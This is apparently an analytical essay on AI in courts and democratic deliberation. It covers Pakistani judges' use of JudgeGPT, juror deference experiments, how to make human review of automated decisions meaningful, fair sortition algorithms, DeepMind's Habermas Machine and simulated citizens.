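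The chat records show how much of their thinking the judges handed over to JudgeGPT. Nearly 60 per cent of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, judges asked the tool to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from them. They did so even though Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to keep control of their decisions and verify the tool's output. A judge who asks for a verdict may still reject it, so this doesn't mean that judges handed over a fifth of their decisions. But they evidently found it easy to cross the line that most court rules draw between assistance and decision.

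Mehmood and colleagues also report that the tool helped courts to resolve more cases. A district where about 20 per cent of judges had received early targeted training resolved 1,848 (6.3 per cent) more cases a year than one where none had. Appeals did not become more common.

This result is less secure than the rest because it comes from comparing districts that had more early trainees with districts that had fewer, rather than from comparing the three groups. Pakistan's records count cases by district, not by judge, and they end in December 2024, before the control group and the general-training group started their courses in February 2025. Judges volunteered for the programme, so districts with many trainees may have been improving for other reasons, although they looked similar to the others beforehand.

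The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3 per cent increase, each of them must have resolved about 30 per cent more cases than before. That would be about 35 extra cases a month, since the average judge in the study decided 115. Yet trained judges sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week. A second group of judges, who took the course that autumn, may account for a little of the increase, but some of the rest probably has another cause.

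The trial also cannot show whether judges caught the tool's mistakes, because nobody deliberately gave them wrong answers. The appeals in the data are early ones within the same courts, and it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse these decisions. The researchers had a GPT model compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the course, without telling it which came first. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for the judges with targeted training and 42 per cent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other, so the opinions were probably no worse written, though a well-written opinion can still rest on a misreading of the evidence.

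### When a judge and an AI disagree

Jurors might one day receive an AI's opinion too. In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the verdict and the sentence. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked whether such citizens would defer more to a judge or to an AI.

In two online experiments, participants read about a killing and used a scale from 1 to 8 to choose between a suspended sentence and prison. In the first, a woman had strangled her husband. Some participants read that he had beaten her regularly, and others that she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to move out. Half of each group learned that an experienced judge recommended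 prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were swapped.

People did not side with the judge when the defendant deserved sympathy, although the researchers had expected them to. They gave the sympathetic defendant a lower average sentence in both experiments, but who had recommended which sentence made no clear difference. The averages were 3.4 for the beaten wife and 5.2 for the other defendant in the first experiment, and 3.6 for the dying woman's son and 6.0 for the other defendant in the second.

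Watamura and colleagues take this to mean that people gave the judge and the AI equal weight, but because the two always disagreed, participants who ignored both would have produced the same averages. To distinguish between these explanations, the experiment would have needed a group that received no recommendation, or one in which the judge and the AI agreed. About half the participants in each sample failed the questions that checked whether they had read the story, which left 787 and 860 people for the main analysis.

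The experiments still suggest that reviewers have to think about a case for themselves when they hear two conflicting opinions, but not when they get a single confident recommendation. Most of the arrangements that courts and agencies now use give the reviewer only one recommendation.

### What real review takes

Checking takes time, and agencies usually buy these systems to save time. An official who approves 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, which is too little to read a file. A court that adopts a drafting tool to clear its backlog will be tempted to treat checking as waste. A safer plan would set the time needed for a proper check in advance and subtract it from the expected savings.

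Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the machine. If a model summarises a claim and leaves out the applicant's hospital letter, an official who reads only the summary can't notice the omission. The American Arbitration Association partly deals with this by letting both sides correct the AI's summary before the AI drafts a decision. Officials could also write down their own view before they see the machine's output. But the bail studies suggest that extra information helps only people who know how to use it. Bail judges seldom get the chance to learn how. They can't find out what the people they jailed would have done, and they don't routinely hear what happened to those they released, although courts could tell them.

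An official needs more than an override button to have real power to refuse a machine's recommendation. Suppose a judge releases a man with a high risk score, and he kills someone. Reporters will ask why she ignored the warning. If his score had been low, she could have pointed to it in her defence. She therefore has a reason to follow the score whatever she thinks of the case. Agencies often make this worse by requiring staff to justify every override while letting them accept a recommendation with one click. They could require reasons in both situations, or in neither.

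Finally, an agency has to measure disagreement by more than the number of overrides. It could have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer, which would show how much the answer changes their decisions. Where later events reveal who was right, it could check whether overrides correct more mistakes than they create. It could also add old cases with deliberately wrong recommendations, as in the mammogram study, and count how many the reviewers catch, while making sure none of those recommendations reaches a real applicant. If reviewers approve most of the wrong recommendations, the agency should treat the system as one that decides alone and ask whether the law allows that.

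## Can AI help citizens deliberate without deciding for them?

An official who reviews a machine's answers starts from the machine's proposal. The organisers of a citizens' assembly can reverse the order, so that members state their own views first and a machine then helps them find where they agree. Whether the members still decide depends on what the machine does with those views.

### What an assembly adds to a vote

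Members of a citizens' assembly spend days on a single subject, question witnesses who disagree with one another, and argue in small groups with people they would never otherwise meet. A poll on whether the pension age should rise collects quick answers, often from people who have never thought about it, and different wording might have produced different answers. An election involves far more people, but each voter has to pick one candidate who has views on hundreds of subjects, and can do so without hearing the other side. Unlike an outside consultant, assembly members will also have to live with what they recommend if it becomes law.

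All this takes time and money, so few people get to do it. The American political scientist James Fishkin calls the problem a trilemma. An election gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require voters to think the issues through. An open online forum lets anyone argue, but well-organised groups can dominate it. An assembly gives its members time to think and an equal chance to speak, but leaves out nearly everyone else. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could ease the trilemma by letting far more people take part in deliberation.

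### How the lot works

A simple lottery can miss whole groups. If one resident in ten belongs to a minority, a random panel of 20 will include none of them about 12 per cent of the time. A bigger problem is that many people turn the invitation down. Organisers typically invite thousands of people at random, and university graduates tend to be over-represented among those who accept. The organisers then set quotas, for example that half the panel must be women, and use a program to draw a panel from this pool that meets the quotas.

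Suppose 20 people volunteer for a panel of four, and the organisers want two women and two men, two people with degrees and two without. A simple lottery would give everyone a 20 per cent chance of selection, but with these quotas the chances depend on how the program chooses among the panels that qualify.

| Chance of selection, per cent | Volunteers | Always one from each group | Smallest chance as large as possible | Every valid panel equally likely |
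|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with degrees | 12 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Men with degrees | 4 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 19.3 |
| Women without degrees | 2 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 38.6 |
| Men without degrees | 2 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 61.4 |

A panel of two men with degrees and two women without would also meet every quota. A badly designed program could choose such a panel every time, and none of the 12 women with degrees would ever serve.

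*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) found something close to this in real pools. For one panel of 75, drawn from 825 volunteers, the average chance of being chosen was 9.1 per cent, but a widely used program gave the unluckiest volunteers at most 0.03 per cent. The team's own program, LEXIMIN, makes the smallest chance as large as the quotas allow, then the next smallest, and so on. It raised the lowest chance in that pool to 2.4 per cent. In the small example, it would pick one person from each group half the time, and half the time it would pick two women with degrees and two men without degrees.

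*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) points out that LEXIMIN can reward lying. In the example, a man who hid his degree would raise his chance of selection from 12.5 to about 53 per cent. LEXIMIN also draws from only a few of the possible panels. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose making every valid panel equally likely, which leaves the organisers no discretion and makes the draw as hard as possible to predict. Their program could do this for 78 of 86 real selection problems. However, in the example, the women with degrees get slightly worse odds than under LEXIMIN.

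A program like this affects who sits on the panel but has no part in what the panel recommends. The organisers' choice of quotas probably matters more than the choice of program. Quotas can give a panel the right mix of ages and qualifications, but it may still consist mostly of people who enjoy arguing about politics.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind went further and put language models into the discussion itself. It named its system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with a group of about five:

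1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft many possible statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging from what that person wrote. The program counts the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election and shows the group the drafts that do best.
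4. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements. The members rank those too, and then choose between the best revised statement and the earlier winner.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. The members never speak to one another, so the machine acts as a go-between.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to write statements for the other five. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. The human mediators had some training and could earn a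 bonus, but they weren't professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether they summed up the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Group members' views also moved closer together. In the first set of groups, everyone in a group was on the same side of the question 23 per cent of the time before the discussion and 39 per cent after it. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge like this. But groups seem to have converged just as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so mediation rather than AI may explain the convergence.

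A machine that looks for agreement can still give weight to minority views. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 29 per cent. After the criticisms, its weight rose to 36 per cent, so the minority evidently gained influence by criticising the first statements.

The researchers also ran an online assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population, over three one-hour sessions in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The members heard no expert witnesses, and the machine can't check facts, so a group that started out misinformed could have agreed on a mistake.

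### Is agreement the right target?

Much of the response since then concerns what the machine is meant to achieve. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg wrote to *Science* in May 2025, and MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises their worry that people may trust such a system because they misunderstand its design and think it is objective. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports two other objections from 2025. Volpe argued that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández argued that choices such as how to combine people's rankings already imply a view about what deliberation is for.

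Suppose three members of a group want a bypass and the other two would lose their homes to it. All five might endorse a statement that the town needs good roads and strong communities, but that wouldn't help a council decide whether to build it. Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that the machine might produce such bland statements for large groups. They suggest that it could instead report what a group agrees on and where it still disagrees, which would help the council more. They don't intend the statements to be binding.

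Newer models can read thousands of opinions at once, but nobody can easily check a summary of them. Tessler and colleagues therefore propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. A model would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. Residents could check the statement from their own table against what they remember writing. But an opinion held by one person at every table, 100 people in all, could disappear at the first stage. Some people might also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement their way. Tessler and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how well the method would work.

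AI can also play a more modest role, helping people talk without speaking for the group. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a heated online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to reword a message. The person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and nobody's position on the policy changed.

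### Accepting a decision after losing

Even a good discussion usually leaves some people on the losing side. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from others makes it easier to accept losing. They recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour.

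About half the participants had already spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. A separately chosen group, also about half, could explore a display showing where the interviewees stood on each proposal and listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. Everyone was then told that the decision had gone against them, whichever way they had voted.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. It raised their willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, although that result could more easily be due to chance. It didn't change their support for the policies, so they seem to have accepted losing without changing their minds. Among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more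 invested and took losing harder. If so, giving people more of a say may make it harder for them to accept decisions they disagree with.

The experiment also has a more worrying side, because the decisions were fake. The researchers chose which interviewees each participant saw, so that the crowd seemed to be against that participant. One person suspected that the percentages weren't real, until hearing their own recording convinced them that the display showed genuine participants. The participants were genuine, but the researchers had rigged the selection. A government could use the same kind of display to win acceptance for a result it had arranged.

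### Who stays away

Using AI may also put some people off taking part in an assembly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about 12 tasks involved in running a discussion, such as checking facts or summarising arguments. Each person considered six of the tasks, three done by AI and three by humans. People were less willing to take part when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was stronger among people who saw AI as risky and weaker among those who thought it benefits society.

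People in the German survey were reacting to short descriptions, and experience might change their minds. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of an online platform at Stanford, where participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as discussions with a human one. But those participants had already agreed to join, while the German survey measured willingness to join. If people who distrust AI avoid an AI-run assembly on facial recognition, its members will be friendlier to the technology than the public is. Organisers could add a quota for attitudes to AI, but this would work only if enough sceptics volunteered.

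A citizen jury (a small citizens' assembly) in Brussels had a similar problem, although people ran it. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, asked residents how an imaginary AI system should ration electricity during a shortage. The organisers recruited 100 volunteers online and in the streets, many of them already interested in AI or civic life, and drew 20 by lot, with quotas. Fourteen came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the third, although the organisers paid them and held the eight-hour sessions at weekends. With only nine people left, the quotas no longer guaranteed a balanced group.

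The jurors compared pairs of invented households and argued about which should get power first. They finished with seven principles, including that the system must not cut anyone off without checking their situation.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman criticise their own project. Because its funding was for work on AI, they had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. One juror complained that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". The jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, but not from any of the local groups that already share energy. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concede that the final list looked much like the vague principles that experts write without consulting anyone.

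The jurors did deliberate, but the organisers had already settled the most important question, without any help from a machine. Similarly, a town that asks its residents where to put surveillance cameras has already decided to have them.

### Simulated citizens

With only nine people left, an organiser might be tempted to fill the other 11 seats with language models. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses a related problem. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can deliberate. The paper's solution is to give people AI representatives that deliberate in their place.

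The Habermas Machine predicts how each member of a group would rank drafts of a group statement. These predictions only determine which drafts the members see, and the members then rank those drafts themselves. If the organisers left out the members' own rankings, the machine would still produce a group statement, but nobody would have approved it.

In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, a language model read each person's interview and predicted their position on the proposals with 82 per cent accuracy. A model this accurate can still get the overall result wrong, depending on how its errors are split between supporters and opponents. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people support a proposal. If the model misreads 18 per cent of each side, it will count 513 supporters and get the result right. If it misreads 22 per cent of the supporters and 14 per cent of the opponents, it is still about 82 per cent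 accurate, but it will count only 473 supporters and the proposal will fail. Simulating more people wouldn't help, because simulations that run on one model share its errors.

The 82 per cent figure also refers to what people thought before they heard from anyone else. In the online assembly, discussion raised support for reducing prison numbers from 60 to 75 per cent. Even a perfect prediction of the members' first opinions would have missed that increase. A better model might predict the changes of mind as well.

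An AI that correctly predicted what citizens would accept would still not have their agreement. If an estate agent's software correctly predicts that a woman would accept €300,000 for her flat, she hasn't sold it. Until she signs, she is free to hold out for more. Estlund's imaginary consent can't replace the missing agreement, because it rests on what people would be wrong to refuse, and a prediction covers only what they would probably accept.

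A simulated assembly also teaches citizens nothing. A member of a real assembly can go back to work and explain to colleagues why she changed her mind about pensions. An assembly of 100 people directly educates very few of a country's citizens, so this loss is easy to exaggerate, but it does give the rest someone like themselves to ask.

The loss of surprise seems more serious. The Brussels juror objected to the question itself, although the organisers had tried to prevent such objections. A simulated juror might object too, but organisers could forbid it in the model's instructions, and nobody would be there to complain. They could also rerun the simulation with different witnesses until they liked the result. When a real assembly reaches an unwelcome conclusion, its members know about it and can tell a newspaper.

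Defenders of simulation can point to the people who never attend. A woman who works nights and looks after her father is unlikely to give up three weekends, however carefully the organisers set their quotas. Without simulation, she would have no voice in the assembly. She might gladly authorise an AI representative if she could see what it said for her and correct it. Fulay and colleagues' display let people do part of this by giving them a button to disagree with their predicted position. Such an arrangement would restore much of her consent. It would also be odd to object that she learns nothing from it, since she learns nothing from an assembly she can't attend, and most people already leave such discussions to members of parliament.

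People who avoid assemblies may also avoid interviews and surveys, which leaves a model with less data about them. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write standard English. The simulation could therefore be least accurate for the people it is meant to include. Organisers could test this by choosing a few of these people at random, paying for a carer and lost wages so they can attend, and comparing what they say in person with what the model predicted.

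Simulated people could also contribute without having a vote. An assembly on pensions might use a model to predict what a night-shift nurse would say about working until 68, and the members could then ask some nurses whether the prediction was right.
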